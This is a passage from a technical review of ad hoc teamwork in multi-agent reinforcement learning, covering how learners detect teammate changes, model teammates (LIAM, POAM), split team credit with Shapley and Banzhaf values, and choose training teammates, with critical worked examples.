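and then applies Bayes' rule to $b^-$. The adjustment keeps the belief from getting too close to 1. After ten consistent observations it is 0.997, which is odds of about 310 to 1. The first move to the heaviest object lowers it to 0.79 and the second to 0.28, so this filter favours the right type after two.

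Adapting this quickly also causes false alarms. A teammate that has not changed will still make two untypical moves in a row about once every 110 steps, and the filter will then favour the wrong type until the next typical move. The table shows how the assumed chance of replacement affects both the delay and the false alarms, starting from ten consistent observations.

| Assumed chance of replacement per step | Contrary moves until the new type is at least as likely | Average steps between false alarms |
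|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain updating) | 10 | Practically no false alarms |
| 0.1% | 4 | About 10,000 |
| 5% | 2 | 110 |
| 20% | 1 | 10 |

The best setting depends on how often teammates change. If the true chance of replacement is 0.1% per step, and half of the newcomers have the same type as the agent they replace, the type changes about once every 2,000 steps. At that rate, the 5% filter would raise about 18 false alarms for every real change.

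The answer also depends on how much harm a false alarm does. In foraging, the learner may lose a step or two by walking the wrong way. In the hunting game of Ravula and colleagues, acting on one false alarm can lose the game, because a predator cannot undo its choice to capture a prey. *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026) studies a robot that shares a workspace with another agent. It counts a detection only if the estimated probability of a switch crosses a threshold close to when the switch actually happens. The paper argues that safety depends on how well the detector does in the worst plausible conditions.

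### Looking for the moment of change

Ravula and colleagues keep the standard belief update and add a detector that identifies when a teammate's behavior changes. When it detects a change, the learner discards all evidence from before that change.

The ConvCPD detector takes as input a grid with one row per type and one column per recent step. Each cell holds the probability that a teammate of that type would take the action observed at that step. The row for the teammate's current type tends to have high values, so when the teammate switches types, the high values move to another row. A convolutional network, a kind of neural network common in image recognition, learns to detect this shift and identify the types before and after it. With six types there are 30 possible switches, so the network has 31 possible outputs, including "no change".

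The network detects a switch when it falls in the middle of its window, so with a 20-step window the detection comes about ten steps late. Plain updating was at least as fast in the example above, but here it is harder to infer from a teammate's moves which prey it is chasing. The program gives each teammate a 0.9 chance of taking the next step on the shortest path to its prey, then adds randomness that lowers this chance to about 0.59 in open space. The shortest paths to two different prey also often begin with the same move.

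With shorter windows, the learner detects a switch sooner but much less reliably. Accuracy was 88% with 20 steps, 72% with 16, 53% with 14 and 22% with 10. With the two shortest windows, the team took longer to catch a prey than when the learner ignored the possibility of switching.

A standard Bayesian change-point method did worst. It assumes that the data between changes come from one fixed distribution, but a predator's moves depend on where it is. For example, a predator that moves up and then turns right may be chasing the same prey the whole time.

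Ravula and colleagues also ran the detectors with a teammate that never switched, which directly shows how false alarms affect performance. The Bayesian method and the two shortest windows slowed the team down. With the 20-step window, the team performed about as well as with no detector. They conclude that ConvCPD improves performance even without switches, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

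ConvCPD still needs a complete list of types and their action probabilities. Its training examples contain at most one switch per window, so it may not work well with a teammate that switches types every few steps.

### LIAM and MeLIBA

LIAM (Local Information Agent Modelling) learns its own description of a teammate, so the designer does not have to write a list of types. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built it for a learner that sees only part of the game. A recurrent encoder turns the learner's own observations and actions into a vector $z_t$. During training, a decoder tries to work out from $z_t$ what the teammate saw and did at the same step. The loss over an episode of $H$ steps is

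$$L = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left[\left(\hat{o}(z_t) - o_t^{j}\right)^2 - \log \hat{\pi}(a_t^{j} \mid z_t)\right],$$

where $o_t^j$ and $a_t^j$ are the teammate's observation and action, $\hat{o}$ is the decoder's reconstruction of the observation, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the probability it gives to the action. After training, the learner no longer needs the decoder. Its policy chooses actions from $z_t$ and the current observation.

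In one test game, two agents must each go to the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour, so they have to exchange messages. The learner does not know in advance how its teammate uses messages. After ten steps, LIAM identified both the teammate's actions and the learner's own colour with more than 90% accuracy.

Papoudakis and colleagues also compared LIAM with a recurrent learner that had no teammate model and with one given all of the teammate's observations and actions. In all three test games, LIAM's return was closer to that of the fully informed learner. But the teammates came from the same ten policies as in training, and each kept its policy for the whole episode. The ten-step figure therefore measures how quickly LIAM recognises a familiar teammate. Because training included no switches, it did not teach the encoder to discard old evidence, so the encoder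 may lag after a switch much as plain Bayesian updating does. The decoder also needs more outputs for each additional agent, which ties this version to a fixed team size.

MeLIBA, which Zintgraf and colleagues published in 2021, also gives the policy a learned description of the teammate. Its autoencoder is variational, so the description can be vague at first and become more precise as evidence comes in. In principle, this lets the policy be more careful with a teammate it has just met. It is unclear how much this helps. When Papoudakis and colleagues gave LIAM a variational encoder, it earned lower returns in the message game than the ordinary version. They suspect that the penalty for departing from the prior distribution was too strict and made the encoder's vectors less informative.

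### Open-OTAF

Neither method was built for teams that change during an episode. *Collaboration with Dynamic Open Ad Hoc Team via Team State Modelling* (Sun, Zhang and Cao, 2025) presents Open-OTAF (Open Online Teammate Adaptation Framework), which is designed for teams whose size and teammate types can change. A two-part inference model estimates the current situation of the whole team, and the learner uses this estimate to choose actions when it can see only part of the game.

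To make situations easier to recognise, Open-OTAF clusters teammates' policies without fixing the number of clusters in advance. It uses a Chinese restaurant process, in which each new customer joins a table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table with probability proportional to a constant. With nine customers at tables of six and three, and a constant of 1, the next customer joins the larger table with probability 0.6, joins the smaller one with probability 0.3 and starts a new one with probability 0.1. Here, the customers are policies and the tables are clusters. The probabilities serve as a prior, which the method then adjusts using observed behaviour, so a teammate unlike any earlier one can get its own cluster.

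Zhang, Yuan and colleagues had used the same process in *Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change* (2023), for a group of controlled agents whose uncontrolled teammates can change policy mid-episode. They argue that descriptions can be uninformative if each teammate's is learned separately, without considering which teammates are alike.

Open-OTAF represents the team as a graph with different kinds of nodes and relationships. An attention network learns how much weight to give each neighbour's message, and it can handle a variable number of teammates.

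Sun and colleagues tested the method in foraging, Wolfpack, FortAttack and a navigation game, and report that it outperformed state-of-the-art methods and converged faster. Faster convergence means the learner needed less training, not that it adjusts in fewer steps when a teammate changes. A higher return doesn't show faster adjustment either, because it could come from the graph network's better handling of team size. A more direct test would switch a teammate at a known step and measure the team's performance from then on.

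### Is an explicit model necessary?

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, ran such a test with a learner that has no teammate model, just an ordinary recurrent network trained only on reward. In the cooking game Overcooked, the learner makes soup with a teammate that may be fast or slow at each of two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving. The learner can also choose which job the teammate does. This is more control than ad hoc teamwork normally allows, but it makes it useful for the learner to know what the teammate is good at.

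In half of the training episodes, the teammate changed once, at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through. In the test, a teammate that was fast at preparing and slow at serving became slow at preparing and fast at serving at step 300 of 600. Soup production fell and then rose again in all three kitchens, and the learner moved the teammate from mostly preparing to mostly serving. So a recurrent network can adapt to an unannounced change without a dedicated model.

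The test gives less information about how fast this happens, because Mon-Williams and colleagues measured the production rate over a sliding window that reaches 25 steps in each direction, which blurs any quicker change. The switch also came in the middle of the range used in training. A comparison with a learner trained only with unchanging teammates would have shown whether the network has to practise with switches to recover from them.

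Mon-Williams and colleagues then tested whether the network's memory contained information about the teammate. For learners trained with teammates that did not change, they fitted linear classifiers to predict the teammate's speed at each job from that memory. Accuracy started at chance and rose during the episode. It was highest for learners that had trained with varied teammates and could assign the jobs, and much lower for learners that could not assign them. They conclude that teammate models emerge when the learner can influence what the teammate does.

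The comparison between the two training conditions supports this, but learners that had trained with only a single teammate also carried more information about speed than those that could not assign jobs. The single-teammate learners had no differences between teammates to learn about, so some of what the classifiers pick up is probably a trace of recent events that any recurrent memory would keep. The learners' behaviour is better evidence that they use the information. Those trained with varied teammates gave each teammate more of the job it was faster at, and made more soup.

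Even a learner that could not see its teammates did well with new ones. In this version, teammates differed in how often they acted at random, and the learner sensed only its own grid cell, the direction it faced and what it was carrying. It delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent learner trained with one teammate and 1.08 for a network with no memory.

LIAM did better than a recurrent learner without a model, but this doesn't necessarily contradict these findings, because its advantage may come more from extra information in training than from having a separate model. LIAM's decoder used the teammate's observations and actions during training. When Papoudakis and colleagues had the decoder predict the learner's own observations and actions instead, the return in the message game was the lowest of all the versions they tried.

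### Adapting from the interaction history

In-context reinforcement learning relies more heavily on memory. A network trains on records of many games, and its weights then stay fixed, so it can adapt to a new teammate only by using the recent history it receives as input. This approach works well in some single-agent tasks.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* introduced ICRL4AHT, a test of in-context reinforcement learning with unfamiliar teammates. It uses OvercookedV2, a harder version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which each of the two cooks sees only a 5 by 5 area and the recipe changes after each correct delivery. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20.

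The benchmark's two main methods are transformers. Algorithm Distillation trains on records of another learner's progress from random to skilled play. To predict the next action in such a record, the network has to reproduce the improvement, so it should also improve when paired with a new teammate. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict a fully trained expert's actions from a sample of play with the same teammate. A third method, AMAGO-Offline, uses the same records but trains to maximise the return.

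The records came from games with 80 teammates trained by reinforcement learning. The test teammates were hand-written programs from four families, ranging from cooks that do little on their own to cooks that can run the kitchen almost unaided. The table gives the mean returns, with a learner that acts at random for comparison.

| Test | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | AMAGO-Offline | Random |
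|---|---|---|---|---|
| New teammates, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New teammates, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

Over 100 episodes with the same teammate, average returns were also hardly higher in the last 20 episodes than in the first 20. In one familiar kitchen, the two transformers averaged −18.0 and −23.4 with the least self-sufficient family of teammates, while the random learner scored 0. The transformers were probably delivering wrong dishes, which a random learner rarely cooks.

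Several obvious remedies did not fix this. Algorithm Distillation normally saw 500 steps of history, which may have been too little given that the training records ran to 14,600 steps. Extending the window to as many as 10,000 steps brought only modest gains in the hardest kitchen. Showing the networks their teammate's actions had mixed effects, and neither larger networks nor a recurrent memory produced clear improvement within a test. Returns were somewhat better with new teammates trained by reinforcement learning, like those in the records, but still did not rise much over time, so unfamiliar styles of play are only part of the problem.

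However, some of the flat curves are hard to interpret. In four of the six familiar kitchens, both transformers scored 40 with the most self-sufficient family, and the random learner scored between 35 and 40. The teammate was evidently doing nearly all the work. A flat curve at 40 indicates a failure to adapt only if a better partner could have earned more, and the score tables do not include best-response returns. The negative scores are stronger evidence of a failure to adapt, because doing nothing would have been better.

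Mon-Williams and colleagues' learner succeeded in a similar game, but it practised with teammates instead of learning from records. Its test teammates also had the same skills as its training teammates, though at different speeds, and it could tell them what to do. Any of these could explain the contrast.

The benchmark does not test changes of teammate. One of its methods, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, could not respond to a change within an episode because it adds new experience to its history only when an episode ends. Algorithm Distillation adds new experience at every step.

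### When a teammate is worth identifying

A learner can also act to find out more about a teammate. In one episode of the message game, LIAM's learner was red but could not see its own colour. By step 7 it had wrongly concluded that it was blue and was walking to the blue landmark. It kept sending different messages and watching how the teammate reacted, and after about ten steps it turned towards the red landmark. The reward in this game depends on how far the agents are from their landmarks, so every step in the wrong direction reduced the reward.

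The earlier choice between a small object worth 1 and a large one worth 2 with a teammate's help shows when accepting such a loss is worthwhile. Cooperative teammates again come to help with probability 0.9 and solitary ones with probability 0.2. Suppose now that only one teammate in ten is cooperative, and that the learner must go to the large object to find out whether a teammate will come.

Going there is worth 0.54 on average, which is 0.46 less than taking the small object. Suppose the first attempt reveals the teammate's type for certain, which is a generous assumption. If the teammate is cooperative, the learner gains 0.8 on every later pair of objects. If it is solitary, the learner goes back to small objects and gains nothing. The average gain is 0.08 per later pair, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the teammate stays for at least six more pairs.

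If the teammate has a fixed chance of leaving after each pair, the learner should make the attempt only when that chance is below about 15%. Real evidence is weaker than in this example, which also weakens the case for trying. If the teammate comes once, the learner's belief that it is cooperative rises from 0.1 to 0.33, which is still below the 3/7 needed for joining to be the better choice.

Teammates in Rahman and colleagues' foraging game stay for 15 to 25 steps, so a learner that takes ten steps to identify one has, on average, about ten left to use what it has learned. When teammates change very quickly, even perfect attention to their moves is of limited use. If the chance of replacement in the earlier filter were 50% per step, a long run of moves typical of one type would leave the learner only 73% sure of the teammate's type at the next step.

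The learner may do better to follow one policy that works reasonably well with everyone if teammates stay only briefly, or if much the same response suits all the likely types. In *JaxAHT*'s tests, modelling teammates helped mainly in scenarios where teammates had distinct roles.

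## What changes when several members of the team are controlled?

So far the designer has controlled only one agent on the team. But a company that supplies warehouse robots may have several working alongside another company's machines. If a box takes three robots to lift and two come from the same company, those two can divide their work in advance, even though the third is unfamiliar.

*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* defines this problem for a team of $M$ agents that share one reward. $C$ is the set of controlled agents and $U$ the set of uncontrolled ones. A sampling procedure $X(U, C)$ forms a new team at the start of each episode:

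1. Draw $N$, the number of controlled agents, which is at least 1 and less than $M$.
2. Draw $N$ agents from $C$ and $M - N$ from $U$.

The algorithm adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the controlled agents' policies to maximise the expected return over all the teams that might form:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{team} \sim X(U, C(\theta))}\,[G],$$

where $G$ is the return.

The problem is ordinary ad hoc teamwork when $N$ is always 1, and it would become ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning if $N$ equaled $M$, since there would be no uncontrolled teammates. The sampling procedure excludes the second case because it requires $N < M$.

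The paper calls the problem open because the number of uncontrolled agents varies, but this number changes only between episodes. In the open stochastic Bayesian game, agents can enter and leave during an episode. A controlled agent therefore has to work out who is on its team, but never has to detect that a teammate has been replaced mid-episode. In the experiments, the team size $M$ is fixed for each task, so adding a controlled agent always means removing an uncontrolled one.

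The StarCraft battles used in the tests come closest to teams that change during an episode, because units can die. But Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* that a dead unit can only take an action that does nothing. It stays on the team, and no new units join.

### A game that defeats copies

*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* uses a small game to show that training one ad hoc agent and copying it for each controlled team member can fail. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Each uncontrolled agent independently chooses 1 with probability 1/3.

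Suppose there is one controlled agent, which chooses 1 with probability $p$. The team wins if it chooses 0 and exactly one stranger chooses 1, or if it chooses 1 and both strangers choose 0. The probability of winning is

$$2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{2}{3}\,(1-p) + \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 p = \tfrac{4}{9}.$$

Since $p$ cancels out, every policy is equally good, and training alone with strangers gives the agent no reason to prefer any of them.

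Now suppose two copies of this agent play with one stranger. The probability of winning becomes

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 2p(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-p)^2 = (1-p)\left(\tfrac{1}{3} + p\right),$$

which is at most 4/9, at $p = 1/3$. Other values of $p$ do worse. If the agent had happened to learn to choose 1 every time, two copies would lose every round.

With assigned roles, one controlled agent always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1. The team wins whenever the stranger chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time. No policy can do better, because the team wins only 1/3 of the time if both controlled agents choose 0, and never if both choose 1.

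The researchers also trained agents on a 25-round version in which each win earned a reward of 3, so the best possible average with two controlled agents was 50. Agents that had trained together averaged 48.9. Copies of an agent that had trained as the only controlled agent averaged 22.5, so they won about 30% of the rounds.

The 4/9 limit applies only to copies that ignore earlier rounds. Two identical agents could choose at random until their choices differed and then keep repeating those choices. Over 25 rounds, they would earn about 48.5 on average. But an agent would never learn this rule without a controlled partner to practise with, so the copies mainly lack training together.

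### How POAM works

*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* also introduces Policy Optimization with Agent Modelling (POAM), an algorithm that trains controlled agents both with one another and with uncontrolled teammates. All controlled agents use the same networks, but each agent's input includes its own identity number, so they can learn different roles. They do not communicate during play.

POAM extends LIAM, which learns its own description of a teammate, to several controlled agents. The encoder turns agent $i$'s own observations and actions into a vector $e_i^t$ that describes the rest of the team. Like LIAM's, the loss has one part for observations and one for actions, but it covers every other agent on the team, controlled or not. POAM uses the same decoders for every teammate, so a larger team needs no extra outputs.

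Two further networks, the actor and the critic, take $e_i^t$ as input. The actor is the policy, which chooses the agent's action. The critic $V_i$ uses the agent's history to estimate the return, and its loss is half the squared difference between this estimate and a target computed from the rewards that followed.

Training then makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic expected. The size of this surprise is the advantage, $A$. POAM uses proximal policy optimisation, which maximises

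$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}.$$

The clip function keeps its first argument between the two limits, so moving the policy much further than $\epsilon$ in one update brings no gain.

This formula assumes that the old policy chose the actions in the data. Suppose an uncontrolled soldier fires 90% of the time in situations where a controlled one would fire 10% of the time. Its data would contain nine times as many shots as the old policy would produce in those situations, which would distort the actor's update. POAM therefore trains the actor only on data from controlled agents.

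The critic can use data from every agent because it learns to predict returns rather than to choose actions. The uncontrolled agents are already competent when training begins, so the critic can learn the value of good situations from their data before the controlled agents can reach many themselves. Its estimates will partly reflect how the uncontrolled agents play, so they may not be exactly right for the controlled ones. But when the researchers trained the critic without the uncontrolled agents' data, performance was much worse in both tasks they tested.

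### More information for the critic, or for the whole team

POAM's critic evaluates a controlled agent's situation without using the strangers' histories. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* tests whether the critic should use them. Suppose the team's return averages 10 with one group of strangers and 2 with another, and the controlled agents cannot yet tell which group they have. If the two groups are equally likely, a critic given only the controlled agents' histories will predict 6. Every action then looks 4 better than expected with the stronger group and 4 worse with the weaker one, whatever the action contributed. A critic that is also given the strangers' histories can predict 10 or 2, which removes most of this noise.

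The paper proves that both kinds of critic give the right advantage on average, assuming their value estimates are unbiased. If those estimates are exact and both methods measure returns in the same way, the extra information reduces the variance when

$$\mathrm{corr}(Q, V) > \frac{\sigma_V}{2\sigma_Q}.$$

$V$ is the expected return given everyone's history, and $Q$ is the expected return after a particular action by the controlled agents. The correlation and the standard deviations $\sigma$ are taken across the strangers' possible histories. The histories help if strangers who raise the team's expected return in general also tend to raise it after that action. In the experiments, critics given the strangers' histories matched or outperformed those without them. The controlled agents do not need these histories after training.

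Another approach is to give the controlled agents one shared decision-maker. Wang, Shi and colleagues use a transformer that reads the histories of all controlled agents and chooses their actions one at a time, taking earlier choices into account. In a battle of three units against five, it outperformed a version of POAM with a shared critic for all five kinds of teammate and needed less than half as much training. However, the transformer combines the controlled agents' observations during play, which POAM cannot do. This extra information may have contributed as much to the result as the transformer did, and real robots would need a reliable link to share it.

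### POAM's results

The researchers tested POAM in a predator-prey game and four StarCraft battles. In the predator-prey game, three predators chase a trained prey for 100 steps and earn a reward of 1 for each step in which at least two of them touch it. In the battles, allied units fight a larger army controlled by the game, and the reward is scaled so that a perfect result earns about 20. The strangers came from teams trained with five standard multi-agent algorithms. The researchers trained each method five times, for 20 million steps each time.

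The table shows how well two alternatives to POAM performed with unfamiliar teammates. MAPPO trains a whole team together. The copied learner trained as the only controlled member of its team. All figures are mean returns, and those with unfamiliar teammates are averaged over every possible number of controlled agents.

| Task | MAPPO with training partners | MAPPO with strangers | Copied learner with strangers |
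|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | 10.6 | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| 5 Marines against 6 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 11.1 |
| 8 Marines against 9 | 19.8 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| 10 Marines against 11 | 19.9 | 17.1 | 15.9 |
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 16.9 | 11.6 | 19.1 |

Neither alternative was reliable. POAM had the highest final return in the predator-prey game, the smallest Marine battle and the Stalker battle. In the two larger Marine battles, the same training without teammate modelling eventually did about as well.

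MAPPO lost the largest share of its score when playing with strangers in the three tasks where POAM came out ahead, so modelling teammates probably helps most where teams have incompatible conventions. The researchers had excluded several tasks in which separately trained teams played well together, so the results provide little evidence of how much POAM would help there.

With one controlled agent, POAM and the copied learner performed similarly. With more than one, POAM always performed better, as the small game suggests. This comparison is more informative than the overall averages, because adding controlled agents also removes strangers, who may be better or worse players.

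POAM's predictions improved during each episode as it saw more of its teammates. It predicted the actions of uncontrolled agents better than those of controlled ones, whose policies kept changing during training.

POAM was first tested with unfamiliar teammates that were trained with the same five algorithms but from new random starting points, which can lead to different conventions. Its returns fell, as did those of the version without teammate modelling. POAM was significantly better than that version in the same three tasks as before, and its advantage was smaller in the other two. In another test, POAM trained with teammates from three of the algorithms and met teammates from the other two only in testing. It again generally did better. In both tests, the new teammates still came from standard algorithms trained on the same task.

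POAM may do worse when agents have different abilities or need very different roles, because all the controlled agents share one set of networks. The experiments covered only similar agents that could not communicate.

### Splitting the value of a team

POAM trains every controlled agent on the full team reward, even if some did nothing useful. In their 2026 axiomatic framework, Wang and colleagues use cooperative game theory to decide how much of a team's value to credit to each agent.

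A cooperative game gives a value $v(D)$ to every group $D$ of agents. For each group, or coalition, $C$, there is a basis game that pays 1 if $D$ includes all of $C$ and 0 otherwise. Any cooperative game is a weighted sum of basis games. The weight $k_C$ is what the members of $C$ add by working together, beyond what the smaller groups within $C$ already account for. All the basis games pay 1 to the full team $\mathcal{M}$, so its value in state $s$ is

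$$v_s(\mathcal{M}) = \underbrace{\sum_{C \text{ all controlled}} k_C}_{\text{internal cooperation}} + \underbrace{\sum_{\text{all other } C} k_C}_{\text{external teamwork}}.$$

Suppose agents 1 and 2 are controlled and agent 3 is not. Each agent can earn 1 alone, any two can earn 2 together, and all three can lift a heavy object and earn 9. Each single agent then has a weight of 1, each pair has a weight of 0, and the trio has a weight of 6. Internal cooperation is therefore worth 2, and external teamwork is worth 7.

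This split is an exact identity, so it holds for any values the groups have, but the learning algorithm never estimates the two parts separately. It receives only the full team's reward and does not measure what a smaller group would earn. The split matters in practice because Wang and colleagues use the number of coalitions, including those with strangers, to set a time horizon.

They also claim to prove that no weight is negative in a superadditive game, where separate groups never lose by joining forces. Their predator-prey task suggests a counterexample. If any two predators can earn 1 and a third adds nothing, the game is superadditive, but the trio's weight is $1 - 3 = -2$. The algorithm nevertheless uses only positive weights.

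### The Shapley axioms

Lloyd Shapley's solution for dividing a team's value splits each weight $k_C$ equally among the members of $C$. In the lifting example, each agent gets $1 + 6/3 = 3$. Wang and colleagues turn three properties of this solution, its axioms, into rules for training each agent's value function $V_i$:

- **Efficiency:** the agents' shares add up to the team's value. This leads to a change in the rewards.
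- **Symmetry:** agents that contribute equally to every group get equal shares. This is a requirement on the networks.
- **Linearity:** if a game is a weighted sum of other games, each agent's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in those games. This leads to a rule for combining returns over different numbers of steps.

The Shapley Machine applies all three rules to an existing algorithm, such as POAM. The Banzhaf Machine leaves out the efficiency rule. It is named after the Banzhaf index, the average of what an agent adds to each possible group of the others. In the lifting example, an agent adds 1 to the empty group, 1 to each single agent and 7 to the other pair, so its index is 2.5. The three agents' indices add up to 7.5, less than the team's total of 9. *Shapley Machine*, an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that other ways of sharing also satisfy the remaining two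 rules, so satisfying those two rules does not guarantee that an agent's value is its Banzhaf index.

Wang and colleagues present a theorem that the Shapley Machine's values are exactly the Shapley values. Besides efficiency, symmetry and linearity, the classical result needs a fourth axiom, that an agent who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. Wang and colleagues write that their basis games already include this axiom, but expressing a game in terms of basis games does not force a sharing rule to satisfy it. The other three axioms do not single out the Shapley value, because giving every agent an equal share of the team's value satisfies all three and still rewards an agent who contributes nothing.

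### How closely the algorithm follows the axioms

For efficiency, each agent's reward becomes

$$R_{t,i} = R_t - \alpha \sum_{j \neq i}\big(V_j(s_t) - \gamma V_j(s_{t+1})\big).$$

The subtracted part is the reward that the other agents' values already account for. The derivation has $\alpha = 1$ and assumes that the team's reward can be split among its members. In the experiments, $\alpha$ is only 0.01, because inaccurate values early in training could make learning unstable.

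With three interchangeable agents and $\alpha = 1$, each agent's value can be a third of the team's expected return. With $\alpha = 0.01$, and ignoring a rescaling that Wang and colleagues apply, this formula would make each agent's value about 98% of the team's expected return, so the three values would add up to nearly three times that return. Wang and colleagues also penalize values that have the wrong total, but the penalty's weight is at most 0.01, compared with 0.5 for the critic's ordinary loss. The trained values are therefore unlikely to satisfy efficiency even approximately.

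The algorithm must also estimate values for the uncontrolled teammates. It does this by giving each teammate's observations to the controlled agents' value network, along with an identity number that no controlled agent is using.

Wang and colleagues prove that symmetry holds if renumbering the agents reorders their values in the same way and changes nothing else. They write that POAM's shared networks meet this condition. But those networks take the agents' identity numbers as inputs, so two agents with identical histories can get different values.

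### Matching coalitions to time horizons

Linearity enters through the $n$-step return, which adds up the rewards for $n$ steps and then uses an estimate of the value of the state reached:

$$G_t^{(n)} = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k R_{t+k} + \gamma^n v(s_{t+n})$$

If the value function is exact, the expected $n$-step return is the same for every $n$. Wang and colleagues rescale the basis games so that each is worth the team's full value, so the games are also equal in value to one another. They then list the coalitions from smallest to largest and match the first to the one-step return, the second to the two-step return, and so on. With three agents there are seven coalitions, so the single agents are matched to the one-, two- and three-step returns, the pairs to the four-, five- and six-step returns, and the trio to the seven-step return.

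Given this matching, each agent's value is, by linearity, a weighted average of returns over one to seven steps. If the weights shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ at each step and the longest return gets the remaining weight, this is truncated TD($\lambda$), a standard reinforcement learning method.

The algebra after the matching is sound, but the matching itself is a definition, and any other matching would satisfy the same equations because all the expected returns are equal. In its theory, *Shapley Machine* gives coalitions of the same size the same horizon, so three agents would need only three horizons.

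Wang and colleagues justify their choice by comparing variances. They prove that longer returns vary at least as much as shorter ones if the errors at different steps are not negatively correlated. They assume that estimates for larger coalitions also vary more, and support this with an experiment in which more varied teams generally produced more variable results. Even if both claims are true, two quantities that rise together need not correspond one to one. Their assumption also implies that coalitions of the same size have equal variance, so it gives no reason to assign three single agents three different horizons.

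The weights are a separate choice. In the lifting example, the rescaled weights are 1/9 for each single agent, 0 for each pair and 2/3 for the trio. With $\lambda = 0.85$, the algorithm would instead assign weights of about 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07 to the pairs and 0.38 to the trio. It would use these weights in any three-agent task, regardless of how much each coalition contributed.

Larger teams soon have too many coalitions, because a team of $M$ agents has $2^M - 1$, or 31 for five agents. Wang and colleagues report 127 for the battle with eight Marines and 511 for the one with ten, but their formula gives 255 and 1,023. Those battles last at most 120 and 150 steps, so the algorithm uses these lengths instead of the number of coalitions. In the eight-Marine battle, the episode length of 120 is less than half of the 255 coalitions, not close to the number of coalitions as they write.

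The experiments give the theory limited support. Performance depended on the horizon in the predator-prey game and the eight-Marine battle, and setting the horizon by the number of coalitions worked well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other horizons might be better in the predator-prey game and the five-Marine battle. In the five-Marine battle, a horizon of 70 worked almost exactly as well as 31 because the weights beyond 31 steps were close to zero, so this comparison cannot show that 31 is special.

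### Results of the Shapley and Banzhaf Machines

Wang and colleagues applied the Shapley Machine and the Banzhaf Machine to POAM and to the version without teammate modelling, in the same five tasks. They report that one of the two machines did best in every task with either starting algorithm. In the two largest battles, however, the horizon equals the episode length, which makes the Banzhaf Machine identical to its starting algorithm. In the ten-Marine battle, the Banzhaf Machine did better than the Shapley Machine when the starting algorithm did not model teammates, so the best result came from the unmodified algorithm.

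The comparisons in the three smaller tasks are more informative. The Banzhaf Machine, whose only change is a shorter horizon, outperformed the original algorithms. The Shapley Machine usually did better still, though sometimes only slightly. Because the Shapley Machine enforces its efficiency rule so weakly, these gains are better evidence for a small change to the rewards than for dividing credit by Shapley values.

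When teammates used unfamiliar conventions, the Shapley Machine based on POAM outperformed both the Banzhaf Machine and ordinary POAM in every task except the ten-Marine battle. When teammates had been trained by unfamiliar algorithms, the Banzhaf Machine usually did about as well or better. Wang and colleagues suggest that efficiency may make it harder to adapt to new types of agent. The confidence intervals were wide, partly because the scores combine teams with different numbers of controlled agents.

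Training the Shapley Machine was also unstable in the two largest battles. Each agent's reward depends on the estimated values of all the others, so Wang and colleagues suspect that errors build up as the team grows. Limiting how much the value estimates could change in one update steadied training with POAM, but did not solve the problem for the version without teammate modelling.

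## Which teammates should a learner be trained and tested with?

Changing the test teammates can change how learners rank, even on the same task, as it did for the Shapley and Banzhaf Machines. The designer also has to choose training teammates, usually without knowing which teammates the learner will meet.

### Dividing by the best possible return

To avoid penalising a learner for having a weak teammate, *JaxAHT* divides the team's return by an estimate of the best response's return. The evaluation toolkit *ZSCEval* proposed this measure in 2024:

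$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{J(\pi_e, \pi_{-e})}{J(\mathrm{BR}(\pi_{-e}), \pi_{-e})}$$

A score of 1 means no partner could do better with that teammate. Suppose two learners each play the cooking game Overcooked with a skilled teammate and a novice, and every dish earns 20 points.

| | Return with skilled teammate | Return with novice | Mean return | Mean normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
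| Best response | 200 | 40 | 120 | 1 |
| Learner A | 180 | 0 | 90 | 0.45 |
| Learner B | 120 | 40 | 80 | 0.80 |

Learner A has the higher raw return, but learner B has the higher normalised return. A is the better choice if the aim is to serve as many dishes as possible and both teammates are equally common. B makes better use of what the novice can do. Normalising gives every teammate the same weight, even if the learner can add only a few dishes with that teammate, so one extra dish adds 0.5 to a learner's score with the novice but only 0.1 with the skilled teammate.

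### Saving agents at different stages of training

Researchers used to write most training teammates by hand, which requires knowing what sensible teammates might do. Newer methods generate the teammates. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced one of the simplest, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents by self-play, varying only the random seed, which sets each network's starting weights. They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end of training. The learner then practised with all 96 copies, whose policies stayed fixed.

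The different seeds supply different conventions, and the different stages supply different levels of skill. The variation in skill mattered a great deal. With a program that imitated human players as the partner, the learner's team delivered an average of 10.6 soups per episode, but only 4.7 when the learner had practised only with fully trained agents. With an untrained partner, the same restriction reduced the average from 8.6 to 1.0. Varying the network design as well helped only when the less skilled agents were left out of training.

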